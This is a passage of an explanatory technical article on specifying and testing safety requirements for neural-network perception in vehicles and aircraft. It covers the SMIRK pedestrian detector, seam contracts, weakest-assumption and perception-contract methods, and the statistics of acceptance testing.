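| Sequences of five images with more than one miss, within 80 m | At most 1% | Adapted from the crossing study |
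| Position error within 80 m | At most 50 cm | Adapted from the crossing study |
| Processing speed | At least 10 images per second | Going faster would hardly shorten the stopping distance |

The 93% figure has the weakest origin. Hawkins and colleagues give it as an example of a possible requirement without deriving it, and it does not appear in the crossing study, the source of several of their other examples. The tests provide some support. In 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian, SMIRK always started to brake at the first opportunity and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 m from the car. But the tests cover only one detector in those scenarios, and it missed far fewer pedestrians than the limits allow, so they do not show that a detector that only just met the limits would be safe.

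*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives a limit on a model's error rate from a safety target. In its example, an aircraft must recognise no-entry signs while taxiing. If misses in successive images are independent, a limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations translates to a limit of 10% on the probability of missing a sign in a single image.

A number can also change its meaning when someone reuses it. The crossing study assumed a camera that takes 30 images per second, so five images span about 0.17 s. SMIRK's camera takes 10 per second, so five images span 0.5 s, in which a car at 70 km/h travels almost 10 m. The same limit of one miss in five images can therefore leave a pedestrian unnoticed for longer.

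### What the measurements say about the limits

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments at the consultancy Adelard, say that requirements must be well-defined, complete and valid. SMIRK's test results show that even a careful team can find it hard to write well-defined requirements.

The requirement on five-image sequences allows more than one miss in at most 1% of them, but the results table uses a limit of 3%. On the final test data, the complete component had more than one miss in 2.3% of sequences. Borg and colleagues report the requirement as satisfied, although this result meets only the limit in the table.

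The 93% has a similar problem. The team divided the number of correct detections by the number of all images, including about 5,900 that contained no pedestrian. A perfect detector would therefore have scored only 96.3%. SMIRK's detector scored 96.1%, which is close to that maximum even though it is only 3.1 percentage points above 93%.

SMIRK's detector on its own produced 2.1 false positives per 1,000 images, twice the limit, even though the team had chosen the cut-off to meet that limit on the development data. The second network, which rejects unfamiliar objects, reduced the rate to 0.15 per 1,000. It also rejected some real pedestrians, so the miss rate within 50 m rose from 0.18% to 3.2%, still well under the 7% limit.

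The final test data contained three simulated people: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. According to the published counts, the second network caused 2,762 additional misses, and 2,546 of them were images of the construction worker. All the additional misses occurred within 50 m, so the miss rate for the worker at that range was roughly 9%, above the limit that the average satisfies. The training data included two men, one in casual and one in business clothes, but nobody dressed for road works.

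SMIRK does have *robustness* requirements, which concern how well the detector handles variation in its input. One requires it to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance but sets no numerical threshold, so the team could treat it as met when accuracy looked similar across groups. A contract that applied the 7% limit separately to each type of pedestrian would have exposed the problem. It would also have exposed a weakness with pedestrians partly outside the camera's view, 22% of whom the complete component missed. Borg and colleagues recorded this second weakness in a log of known errors, which AMLAS requires so that the designers of other parts can allow for it.

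### When an assumption fails

Formally, a contract requires nothing of a component once an assumption fails, but a contract for a real car must cover that situation. Gauerhof and colleagues distinguish two cases. The detector must keep working despite defined faults, such as a camera lens scratched with age, so the training and test data must include images with those faults. Outside the operational design domain, the detector has no requirements to meet, and the car switches to a safe state or returns control to the driver. The vehicle's designer is responsible for making that transition safe.

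In SMIRK, once the second network rejects an object, the car does not brake for it, whatever later images show. This rule favours avoiding ghost braking over avoiding missed pedestrians. It relies on a driver who can still brake, and a driverless car would have nobody to do so.

The second network covers only part of the contract's assumptions. It compresses an image, reconstructs it and treats a large difference between the two as a sign of something unfamiliar. The team first gave it whole images, and it showed promise at detecting nightfall and heavy fog but could not detect a strange object. They then gave it only the area around each detected object, which worked better for objects but no longer covered the whole scene. It also does not run for objects closer than 10 m, where its results were unreliable. A contract should state which assumptions the component checks and which the rest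 of the car has to check.

Each of these duties needs an owner. AMLAS takes the safety requirements for the whole system, including the acceptable level of risk, as given, so the component's developers do not have to defend them. The SMIRK project also separated development from testing. Engineers from one company trained the detector with a research institute, and engineers from another company tested it on data that the developers had not used. Yet the published safety case largely conceals who contributed what, because the industrial partners were very reluctant to have their names attached to anything that might imply liability. Borg and colleagues accept that this weakens their work, and say that such legal discussions can stall a research project completely. The same reluctance could make the column of responsible parties the hardest part of a commercial contract to fill in, regardless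 of how liability is legally assigned.

### Seam contracts

SMIRK's requirements are spread over several documents, and a program could not read most of them. Schuler, in *Architecting Self-Adaptive Systems with Learned and Symbolic Components*, a doctoral project at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, proposes to gather such information in a *seam contract*. A seam is the point where the output of a learned component becomes a fact or a command for a part that follows explicit rules, as when a detector's box becomes "pedestrian ahead" for the braking controller. The contract belongs to this connection and not to either component. It has four elements:

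- A *typed boundary object* is the data that crosses the seam, with a declared format. For a detector, it could hold the box, the label, the confidence score, the time of the image and the version of the model.
- A *versioned constraint bundle* is a numbered set of the rules that apply to the data, such as how old a result may be, what the receiving part may assume about calibration, and who is responsible for what.
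- A *runtime monitor* checks each boundary object against the current rules and triggers a prepared response if one of them fails.
- A *decision trace* records which version of the contract applied, what the monitor checked and what happened.

The version numbers address a problem seen in SMIRK, where one document has a limit of 1% and another has 3%. The difference could not have gone unnoticed if both figures had come from the same numbered bundle. After a crash, the trace would show investigators whether the detector had delivered a result late or the controller had failed to act on a good one.

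The monitor can check only some of the rules directly. It can compare every result's timestamp with the clock, but it cannot tell from a single result whether the scores are calibrated or whether the traffic still resembles the test data. Schuler assigns such assumptions to statistical tests and evidence collected outside operation. The seam contract makes clear that someone must provide this evidence, but the entries that matter most for a learned component, its error rates and its calibration, still depend on the same kind of testing as before.

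In *Beyond Monolithic Models*, Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola (2026) include calibration limits in the declared type of a boundary object. They list as an open problem how a contract can describe random outputs and remain checkable. They also acknowledge that a system trained as a whole can perform better because its parts adapt to each other in ways that no one has written down, and that adding a seam loses some of this advantage. Schuler adds that too many seams would burden a system with specifications and checks, while too few would leave important assumptions unstated.

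Schuler proposed seam contracts with a defined framework and an evaluation plan, but had not yet built the supporting tool, seamKIT, or tried the method on its two planned test cases, a simulated perception system and an office assistant based on a language model. The evaluation would measure how many violations the monitors catch, how much they slow the system, and how often retesting misses a fault when engineers retest only the parts that the contract marks as affected by a change. No results seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

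## Deriving the requirement from the rest of the system

The SMIRK team took most of its limits from earlier projects and examples. Engineers can also derive such limits from the rest of the system. They know the controller's program and the physics of the vehicle, so they can calculate how large the perception errors can be before the vehicle becomes unsafe, and make that limit the learned component's requirement. The braking example above is a simple case. The controller brakes at an estimated 30 m, and the vehicle stays safe if the estimate is up to 6.75 m too high.

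That calculation involved one decision and one number. A vehicle that steers by camera makes many decisions a second, and each one changes the next camera image. The tolerable error also varies with the vehicle's position, because a mistake that is harmless in the middle of a lane can take a car at the edge off the road. In 2023, two research groups published methods for deriving the requirement for such vehicles. One uses only the controller and the physics, while the other also uses samples of the network's output.

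### The weakest assumption

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, divide a vehicle into two parts. M₁, which engineers can model, contains the controller and the dynamics, or how the vehicle moves in response to commands. M₂ contains the camera and the neural network. Nobody can model M₂ precisely, because the images depend on light, weather and much else. M₁ passes M₂ only the vehicle's true state, which the camera captures in an image, and M₂ returns only the network's estimate of that state, which the controller acts on.

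By the assume-guarantee rule, the vehicle is safe if M₂ guarantees an assumption under which M₁ is safe. The rule does not specify which assumption to use. The method of Păsăreanu and colleagues computes the *weakest* one, which a perception component satisfies if and only if the whole vehicle is safe with that component. A stricter requirement would reject some safe components, and a looser one would accept some unsafe ones. The weakest assumption links a component's contract to the safety of the vehicle, a link that Păsăreanu and two co-authors had not worked out when they proposed contracts for neural networks in 2018.

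The method represents M₁ as a state machine, which has a finite number of states and labelled steps between them. Continuous quantities such as position therefore become intervals. The researchers first check that M₁ is safe when every estimate is correct, so that any remaining danger comes from perception errors. They then apply an algorithm adapted from one that Păsăreanu had helped to develop for ordinary software:

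1. Combine the model with an error state, so that every step that breaks the safety property leads there. Hide all labels except the true states and the estimates.
2. Propagate the error backwards. If the model can go from some state to the error state without a further estimate, treat that state as an error too, and repeat.
3. Make the result deterministic. Where one sequence of labels can lead to several states, merge them into one. If any of them is an error, the merged state is an error.
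4. Add a state in which everything is allowed, for sequences that the model can never produce.
5. Remove the error state and all steps into it. The remaining state machine is the weakest assumption.

The second step identifies which estimate to forbid. Suppose an estimate makes the controller steer towards the edge, and the vehicle leaves the road one step later. No perception component could prevent the accident at that later step, so the algorithm forbids the earlier estimate. The third step makes the requirement conservative by allowing a sequence of estimates only if every run of the model with that sequence is safe.

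### An aircraft that taxis by camera

Păsăreanu and colleagues tried the method on an experimental system that keeps an aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway. Its 24-layer neural network, TaxiNet, uses a picture of the taxiway to estimate the plane's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. The controller can respond by steering the plane straight on, left or right. For safe operation, their industrial partner required the plane to stay within 8 m of the centre line and never point more than 35 degrees away from it.

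In the coarsest model, the plane is left of centre, near the centre or right of centre, and it points left, straight ahead or right. The network therefore has nine possible estimates. One derived requirement concerns a plane that is between 2.7 and 8 m to the right of the centre line and points more than 11.66 degrees further to the right. The network may then output any of three estimates:

- The plane is right of centre and points right, which is true.
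- The plane is right of centre and points straight ahead.
- The plane is near the centre and points right.

Two of these are wrong, but all three make the controller turn left, which is the only command that keeps the plane within its limits from this position. Elsewhere on the taxiway, the model allows a wider range of outputs from the network.

| True position and heading | Commands that are safe | Permitted estimates |
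|---|---|---|
| Near the centre, pointing straight ahead | Any | All nine |
| Right of centre, pointing straight ahead | Straight on or left | Six |
| Right of centre, pointing right | Left | Three |

An ordinary accuracy test counts every wrong estimate as a failure, so it can be a very poor measure of a network's safety. If errors in position and heading are independent, the error rates that the researchers measured for TaxiNet imply that a plane in the last row of the table gets an entirely correct estimate only about 31% of the time, but a permitted one about 74% of the time. The second figure is the relevant one for safety, though neither would be acceptable in a real aircraft.

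Engineers can test these requirements on single images if they know where the plane was when the camera took each one. Păsăreanu and colleagues proved that a network that meets all the requirements also satisfies the weakest assumption. Their industrial partner was using the requirements to help specify what the network should do.

During operation, however, the plane's true position is unknown, and only the network's estimates are available. The researchers therefore computed a version of the assumption that refers only to the estimates. This version is more restrictive, and for some systems it could rule out every possible sequence of estimates. It works for the taxiing model because the plane starts on the centre line and each command has exactly one effect, so the past estimates determine where the plane is. After one right turn, for example, this version accepts only estimates that make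 the controller turn left. The model omits wind and skidding, either of which could move a real plane away from the position the estimates imply.

This version is also small. In the coarsest model, the controller and dynamics had 99 states and the assumption had 7. In the finest, with 101 position intervals and 303 possible estimates, the controller and dynamics had 92,709 states and the assumption had 301. The assumption grew in proportion to the number of intervals, while the model grew roughly with the square of that number. Halving the width of the position intervals to get the finest model raised the time a laptop took to compute the assumption from 3 seconds to about 82, so the method could quickly become impractical for a vehicle with many more variables. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest grouping estimates that have the same effect on the controller.

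Because the small version needs only the estimates, it can serve as a runtime monitor that aborts the run as soon as the network breaks the assumption. The researchers checked by computer that the model plane never breaks either limit with this monitor in place. To estimate how often the monitor would intervene, they ran the network on 11,108 images from their industrial partner, counted how often each true state led to each estimate, and put these frequencies into the model. The probability that the network breaks the assumption at some point tended towards 1 as the run lengthened for both versions of the network they tried, though much more slowly for the more accurate one.

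If each stretch of a long run carries some risk, a violation becomes almost certain, so the trend itself reveals little about TaxiNet. The error rates are more informative. In the published model, the network reports a plane that points right as pointing straight ahead 38% of the time, and as pointing left 11% of the time. A monitor can make such a network safe only by stopping the plane often, which is usually a safe response on a taxiway but has no equivalent for an aircraft about to land.

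The rule's other premise, that the camera and network satisfy the assumption, remains unproved. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a formal proof infeasible because it would have to cover the network and everything that can affect an image. Their method produces a requirement exactly strict enough for the model, but engineers still need other evidence that a network meets it.

### Perception contracts

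A group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign developed the other method. A *perception contract* assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of permitted estimates. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, state the two conditions that it has to meet:

- *Conformance*: in every state and environment that the contract covers, the network's real output lies in M(x).
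- *Correctness*: the vehicle meets its safety requirement whatever estimates the controller receives, as long as each one lies in M(x).

If both conditions hold, the vehicle is safe. Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares this to driving with an imprecise speedometer. A driver who knows the speedometer is never off by more than 5 miles per hour can avoid speeding by keeping its reading 5 below the limit. Conformance is the claim that the error stays within 5 miles per hour, and correctness is the claim that a driver who leaves this margin never speeds.

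The two conditions conflict. If M(x) contains every possible output, any network conforms, but the proof of correctness fails because the controller might receive any estimate. If M(x) contains only the true state, correctness is easy to prove, but no real network conforms. The difficulty is finding sets between these extremes that satisfy both conditions.

The group's early solution, described in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021), was to centre each set of allowed outputs on the network's typical output, estimated from data, and then make the set as large as it could be without endangering the vehicle. This made the sets safe by construction. Under some conditions, over 90% of the network's outputs fell inside them, but in certain positions the sets matched the network poorly.

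### Keeping a car in its lane

*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term *perception contract* and a general theory. The theory starts from a vehicle that is provably safe when every estimate is correct. The proof uses an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. An estimate is acceptable, however far it is from the truth, if the controller still preserves the invariant when acting on it.

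Their main study simulates a small electric car on a straight road with lanes 4 m wide. The network estimates the car's distance from the centre of the lane and its heading, and the car must not stray more than 2 m from the centre. The invariant combines distance and heading into a single measure of how far the car is from driving straight along the centre and requires that this measure never increase.

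This invariant turned out to be too strict. When the car is almost exactly in the centre, a tiny error in the estimate can place it on the wrong side of the line. The controller then steers it slightly away from the centre, which is harmless but breaks the invariant. The researchers relaxed the invariant so that the measure may increase as long as it stays below a small threshold. They had divided the car's possible positions and headings into 40 regions. The network made some unacceptable estimates in 18 of them under the strict invariant, but in only 10 under the relaxed one. Whether a network passes can therefore depend on which invariant the engineers use to prove safety.

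To build the contracts, the researchers collected 24,144 simulated images of roads with two, four or six lanes, by day and at dawn, and recorded the true state and the network's estimate for each. A program marked each pair as acceptable or not. A learning algorithm then built a *decision tree*, a series of yes-or-no conditions, that separated the two groups. A solver searched for a pair that the tree classified as acceptable but that would break the invariant. If it found one, it added the pair to the data as a counterexample, and the learning algorithm built a new tree. For speeds between 2.5 and 3 m/s, the procedure produced a contract for every region. It took 15 rounds on average in the 30 regions where all the estimates were acceptable, and about 30 rounds in the rest.

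One published contract applies when the car is 0.6 to 1.2 m left of the centre and points 6 to 9 degrees towards it. The contract adds the position error in metres to the heading error in radians. If the sum is below 0.163, the heading error must be below 0.132 radians (about 7.6 degrees). Otherwise, the sum must be below 0.415, and the car's position and heading must meet a further condition.

These limits restrict only errors that make the car seem closer to the centre, or more sharply turned towards it, than it really is, because such errors make the controller correct too little. Opposite errors make the controller steer back harder, which does no harm in this region. A person writing the requirement by hand would probably have set the same limit in both directions. Astorga and colleagues doubt that people could write such contracts at all, since they would have to foresee which errors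 a network makes in each region.

A contract also has to account for quantities that the network does not estimate, such as speed. In one test image, the car was in the right-hand lane of three, but the network found only two lanes and placed the car in the left one. The car was moving slowly enough that the resulting steering preserved the invariant, but at a higher speed it would not have. The estimate still violated the contract, so the low-speed test exposed the fault.

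The researchers then tested the contracts on 800 simulated drives of 20 seconds each. They compared each contract's result for an estimate with a direct check of whether that estimate preserved the relaxed invariant. The two agreed in 99.9% of cases in the regions where all the original estimates had been acceptable, and in 80% to 89% of cases in the other regions, depending on which variables the contract could use. In a similar study of a farm robot that drives between rows of crops, the corresponding figures were 100% and 83% to 99%.

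The regions where the network is weaker are also more dangerous. They include positions where the car is far from the centre and facing away from it, and where the network's mistakes sometimes lead the car off the road. The procedure can still produce a contract for such a region by excluding the unacceptable estimates, but the network does not conform to that contract, so the existence of a contract does not show whether the network is good enough.

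Even the proof of correctness had a small gap. The solver approximates some functions, and it occasionally returned counterexamples that the contract already excluded. When it returned only counterexamples of this kind, the researchers accepted the contract as safe, though they acknowledge that they had not strictly proved it.

### Landing an aircraft by camera

Li and colleagues applied perception contracts to a harder problem, landing an aircraft using a camera. In their simulation, the aircraft starts 2,300 m from the touchdown point at a height of 120 m and descends at an angle of 3 degrees. A neural network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position and orientation. The safety requirement is that the aircraft stays inside a series of boxes in the air, which get smaller towards the runway. If it leaves them,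 it has to abandon the landing.

Their procedure builds a contract and searches at the same time for the lighting conditions in which it holds:

1. Collect enough samples to estimate how often the network conforms. To be 99.9% confident that the true rate is at most 1 percentage point below the measured one, the formula ln(1/0.001) ÷ (2 × 0.01²) gives about 34,500 samples. The researchers used 40,000.
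2. Fit a function that gives the network's typical estimate for each true state. This is the centre of the permitted set.
3. Fit another function for the size of the set, so that the required share of the samples lies inside it.
4. Calculate every position the aircraft could reach if each estimate could lie anywhere in its set. If all these positions are inside the boxes, the contract is correct.
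5. Otherwise, divide the starting positions into smaller groups, exclude the lighting conditions in which the estimates were worst, and build the contract again.

After 12 rounds, the procedure found a correct contract. The contract assumes that the lighting condition is one of those that remain, and guarantees that estimates lie in the permitted set. In effect, the method calculates part of the operational design domain instead of taking it as given.

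The excluded conditions included some at normal brightness. The network failed there when the sun stood at about 14 to 23 degrees to the runway, because glare made the runway too bright to find the points on it. In dimmer light, sun at the same angles lit the runway well enough for the network to work reliably. An assumption of "daylight" would have included the glare and excluded some dim conditions that were safe.

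The researchers also studied a drone that flies through a series of gates in a simulated laboratory with varying fog and light. Its perception was much more sensitive, so they required less conformance.

| Result | Landing | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance required | 90% | 70% |
| Conformance on the samples used to build the contract | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Conformance in simulated flights | 98.6% | 93.6% |
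| Flights under the proved conditions that met the safety requirement | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Flights under excluded conditions that broke it | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The last two rows suggest that the method separated good conditions from bad ones well. For another set of starting positions, the method returned a combination of positions and lighting as a counterexample. The aircraft broke the requirement in all 30 landings simulated under those conditions.

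The safety proof assumes that every estimate lies in its permitted set. In the 30 simulated landings, about 410 of roughly 30,000 estimates did not, which is nearly 14 per landing. The aircraft still landed safely, presumably because one bad estimate among many good ones does little damage. One of the 30 flights left the range of positions that the proof calculated, although it stayed inside the boxes. The claim that the aircraft lands safely therefore rests mainly on the simulated flights, because the proof applies only to a network whose estimates all lie in their permitted sets.

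The main limit of perception contracts is that full conformance cannot be proved. Astorga and colleagues explain that a proof would need a formal description of which images can arise from each true state, and no such description exists. Researchers can only check conformance on samples for which they know the true state, from a simulator or from a test site with extra position sensors. Li and colleagues note that their guarantees depend on the aircraft meeting the same mix of conditions in service as in the data. Their confidence calculation also strictly requires samples that were not used to build the contract, but they used the same samples to build the contract and to calculate confidence.

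The two approaches also suit different stages of a project. A manufacturer can calculate a weakest assumption before any network exists and put it in a supplier's contract. The landing procedure needs an existing network, because it checks whether that network's behavior is good enough and in what lighting. Each result applies to a particular controller and vehicle, so changing either can change what the network has to achieve.

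### Methods since 2023

The Illinois group has since extended its contracts from keeping a system within limits to returning it to a path. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a *Lyapunov function*, which measures how far a system is from its goal. If its value keeps falling, the system converges on the goal. The contract is correct if the value falls for every estimate it permits.

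A simplified, one-dimensional case shows which errors this allows. An aircraft is x metres to one side of its path and steers back at a rate proportional to its estimated offset, x + δ, where δ is the perception error. The square of the offset shrinks as long as x(x + δ) is positive, which is certain if the error is smaller than the offset. An aircraft 20 m off its path still steers the right way with an error of 15 m, but at 1 m, an error of 2 m can send it the wrong way. The permitted error shrinks to zero as the aircraft approaches the path, so no real network could satisfy the contract all the way there. The researchers therefore require the aircraft only to come within 3.6 m of the path. In the simplified case, any network with errors below 3.6 m would achieve this.

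They tested the method on simulated images and on Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with varying brightness and snow. For both sets of images, the method found a contract and the conditions under which the landing system is stable. They again estimated conformance from samples.

Other researchers start from a known range of errors and calculate whether a given controller can tolerate it. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) does this for the worst possible sequence of errors and outside disturbances over a fixed period. *VISION-SLS* (2026) designs safe control around an error bound learned from data. In a hardware experiment with a car-like vehicle, a constant bound covered 99.8% of the estimates along the route, which is far better than 92.4% but still measured on only one set of samples. Miao, Darir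 and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use perception contracts to correct a network's estimates while a car is driving, and suggest that incomplete conformance may explain the dangerous cases their method could not make safe.

Engineers can't tell from any of these requirements how dangerous a vehicle is if its network breaks them. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of contracts in general in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*. Three of them also worked on the weakest-assumption study, and the new paper returns to the taxiing aircraft. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones, so the researchers model its errors separately for each kind of light and calculate the probability of an accident. They can also work backwards from the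 highest acceptable probability, but this gives a condition on where the plane may start instead of a requirement on the network.

All these methods derive what perception must provide to the controller. The controller can also have to meet requirements for perception to work. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* shows this for a warehouse robot that must keep 0.40 m away from a worker. The perception component already exists, and a language model is to write the controller. The perception component's error limit for the worker's position applies only at low turning speeds, because the camera image and the laser scan no longer match in a fast turn. A controller that turns the robot too fast therefore makes the position estimates it uses unreliable.

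A requirement that covered only the robot's task would leave this out. The quotient includes it automatically, because the missing part must provide whatever the existing parts assume. Engineers can recalculate the quotient when a neighbouring component's contract changes. The controller must also allow for the age of each estimate, since the robot and the worker may both have moved since the last observation. If the reported distance is 0.40 m, the true distance may be smaller. Testing the controller with an ideal stand-in for the perception component would not reveal excessive turning, because the stand-in would give accurate positions however fast the robot turned.

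## Acceptance criteria and the testing they demand

A contract can require a detector to miss at most 7% of pedestrians, and a calculation can show that the car is safe if the detector complies. An *acceptance criterion* specifies in advance how to decide whether a particular detector complies. It has five parts, which the table lists for an illustrative requirement on a braking detector.

| Part | Example |
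|---|---|
| Definition of failure | The detector does not report a pedestrian by the time the car is 50 m away |
| Population of situations | Encounters with pedestrians on rural roads in daylight, in the proportions in which cars meet them |
| Threshold | Fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 encounters |
| Confidence level | 95% |
| Rule for choosing test cases | A random draw from the population, made by someone other than the developer |

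If any one of these is missing, two careful testers could reach opposite verdicts on the same detector. Most of SMIRK's requirements give a threshold and define the failure, but a threshold of 7% does not specify how sure the tester must be that the true rate is below it.

### Counting failures

The definition of failure must distinguish missed pedestrians from false alarms because they lead to different hazards. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that repeatedly decides whether to allow a self-driving car's next movement or intervene. In their example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions in one kind of traffic, including two false alarms and two misses. They found that a log that records failures without their types can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when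 the assessor tries to use it cautiously.

The definition must also state what to divide by. Two misses in 50,000 decisions is a miss rate of 0.004%, but if the monitor needed to intervene in only 100 of those decisions, it missed 2% of the dangerous cases.

False alarms are hard to recognise once the car has acted. If it brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad describe how analysts use data recorded just before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it. The result depends on the analysts' model of the car and other road users, so the label "false alarm" can be wrong.

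The population of situations is usually called the *operational profile*, which gives the probability of each input in actual use. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) measures a learned classifier by the probability that it misclassifies an input drawn at random from this profile. The paper distinguishes testing to assess reliability from testing to find faults. A team looking for faults picks the hardest cases it can think of, so the failure rate it sees is a poor estimate of the rate on the road.

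Testers can still include extra cases of a rare situation if they know how rare it is. Suppose 10% of encounters with pedestrians happen at night, but half of the tests do. If the detector misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 10% at night, the raw average is 6%. Weighting each rate by how often its situation occurs gives 2.8%.

### Tests without a failure

The simplest acceptance test allows no failures at all. If a component fails with probability p, it passes one test with probability 1 − p, and it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants a component that is no better than the threshold to have at most a small probability α of passing them all:

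(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α, and therefore n ≥ ln(α) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a threshold of 1 in 1,000 and a confidence level of 95%, p is 0.001 and α is 0.05. The formula gives 2,994.2, so the tester needs 2,995 tests without a failure. At 95% confidence, the result is close to 3 ÷ p when p is small.

| Threshold | Tests at 95% confidence | Tests at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 42 | 64 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
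| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3.0 million | About 4.6 million |

A 95% confidence level means that a component whose failure rate is at or above the threshold would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean that the component has a 95% probability of being good.

A test that allows no failures also rejects many good components. A detector that fails once in 2,000 encounters is twice as good as the threshold requires, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 encounters without a failure. A detector ten times as good as required has a 74% chance. A supplier who wants to be fairly sure of passing must therefore build a component far better than the contract requires, or agree on a longer test that tolerates some failures.

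The formula assumes that the tests are independent, but camera images rarely are. At 10 images per second, SMIRK would process 2,995 images in about five minutes. If those images show only 30 pedestrians, and the system detects each pedestrian either in every image they appear in or in none, the tester has effectively run 30 tests. Thirty tests without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 10%.

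Salako and Muhammad count each of the component's decisions, rather than each sensor reading, as one test, but they note that even successive decisions are only approximately independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, model this dependence with a separate probability that a run fails when the previous run has failed. For a detector, testers can avoid much of the dependence by counting encounters instead of images.

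### Tests with some failures

If the criterion allows failures, the tester needs an upper bound on the true failure rate. The usual choice is the *Clopper-Pearson bound*. After k failures in n independent tests, it is the value of p for which k or fewer failures would have had a probability of exactly α:

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α, summed over i from 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n tests fail. With k = 0, only the term (1 − p)ⁿ remains, which gives the formula for tests without a failure. To support a rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, the tester needs the following numbers of tests:

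| Failures allowed | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 6,294 |
| 5 | 10,511 |

In Salako and Muhammad's example, two misses in 50,000 decisions give an upper bound of about 0.013% on the miss rate, about three times the observed rate. If the log had listed four failures without their types, all four might have been misses, and the bound would have been about 0.018%.

The tester has to choose a row before starting. Suppose the tester plans to run 2,995 tests with no failures allowed, sees one failure, and then extends the series to 4,742 tests, which allows one failure. A component exactly at the threshold now has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%, although each row is correct on its own.

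### Failure rates too low to test

The amount of testing needed grows in proportion to how rare failures have to be. The most quoted requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that this isn't excessive. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure in 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. But to support the rate at 95% confidence, testers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, which is roughly 342,000 years for one aircraft or 342 years for a thousand.

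NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no statistical method would make such tests practical. Their example is a system with an even stricter requirement, a probability of failure of at most one in a billion during a 10-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement runs for about 10 billion hours on average before it fails. Testers running 10 copies would wait about 114,000 years on average for a failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait about 114 years.

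They examined three ways of shortening the wait, one of which is to run the tests faster than real time. This works for a system that receives one input a day, because testers could finish the tests in about 1.3 years if each took a tenth of a second. A flight control system receives at least ten inputs a second, so there is little time to save, and checking whether each output was correct can take longer than producing it.

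Another approach is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli applied this to data from an earlier experiment. One program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less.

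The remaining way to avoid such a long test is to run several separately written programs and take a vote. If three programs each fail once in a million runs, and they fail independently, at least two fail together in only about 3 of every 10¹² runs. However, when Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently. Some inputs are harder than others, so programmers working separately make mistakes on the same ones. Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers would have to measure the rate of joint failures directly, which takes as long as the test they were trying to avoid.

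Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, found that neural networks with the same vision task can also make correlated errors, even when they have separate training data, architectures and training. A car with two such detectors may well be safer than a car with one, but its manufacturer cannot multiply their miss rates to calculate how often both will miss the same object.

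Butler and Finelli's argument applies to extremely low failure rates, and most requirements on learned components are much looser. For SMIRK's 7% limit on misses, 42 independent tests without a miss would be enough to show with 95% confidence that the component meets the limit. Claims about the whole vehicle do involve extremely low rates, and they require a way to combine the bounds for its components.

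### Evidence from outside the test

Both replies to Butler and Finelli accept their arithmetic but add evidence from sources other than running the system. One starts with what the assessor already has reason to believe. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) ask how far a self-driving car must travel without a fatality to show that it is as safe as human drivers, who caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in their US data. The formula for tests without a failure gives 275 million miles.

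Now suppose that the manufacturer aimed for a car 100 times safer than that, and that an assessor is 90% confident, before any road test, that it succeeded. The assessor has no idea how bad the car is if it did not succeed. Zhao and colleagues therefore assume the case that is hardest to detect, in which such a car is only just worse than human drivers. The calculation then needs only a few steps:

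1. The odds that the car meets its goal start at 9 to 1.
2. For 95% confidence they have to reach 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply them by about 2.1.
3. Miles without a fatality multiply the odds by that factor after about 69 million miles.

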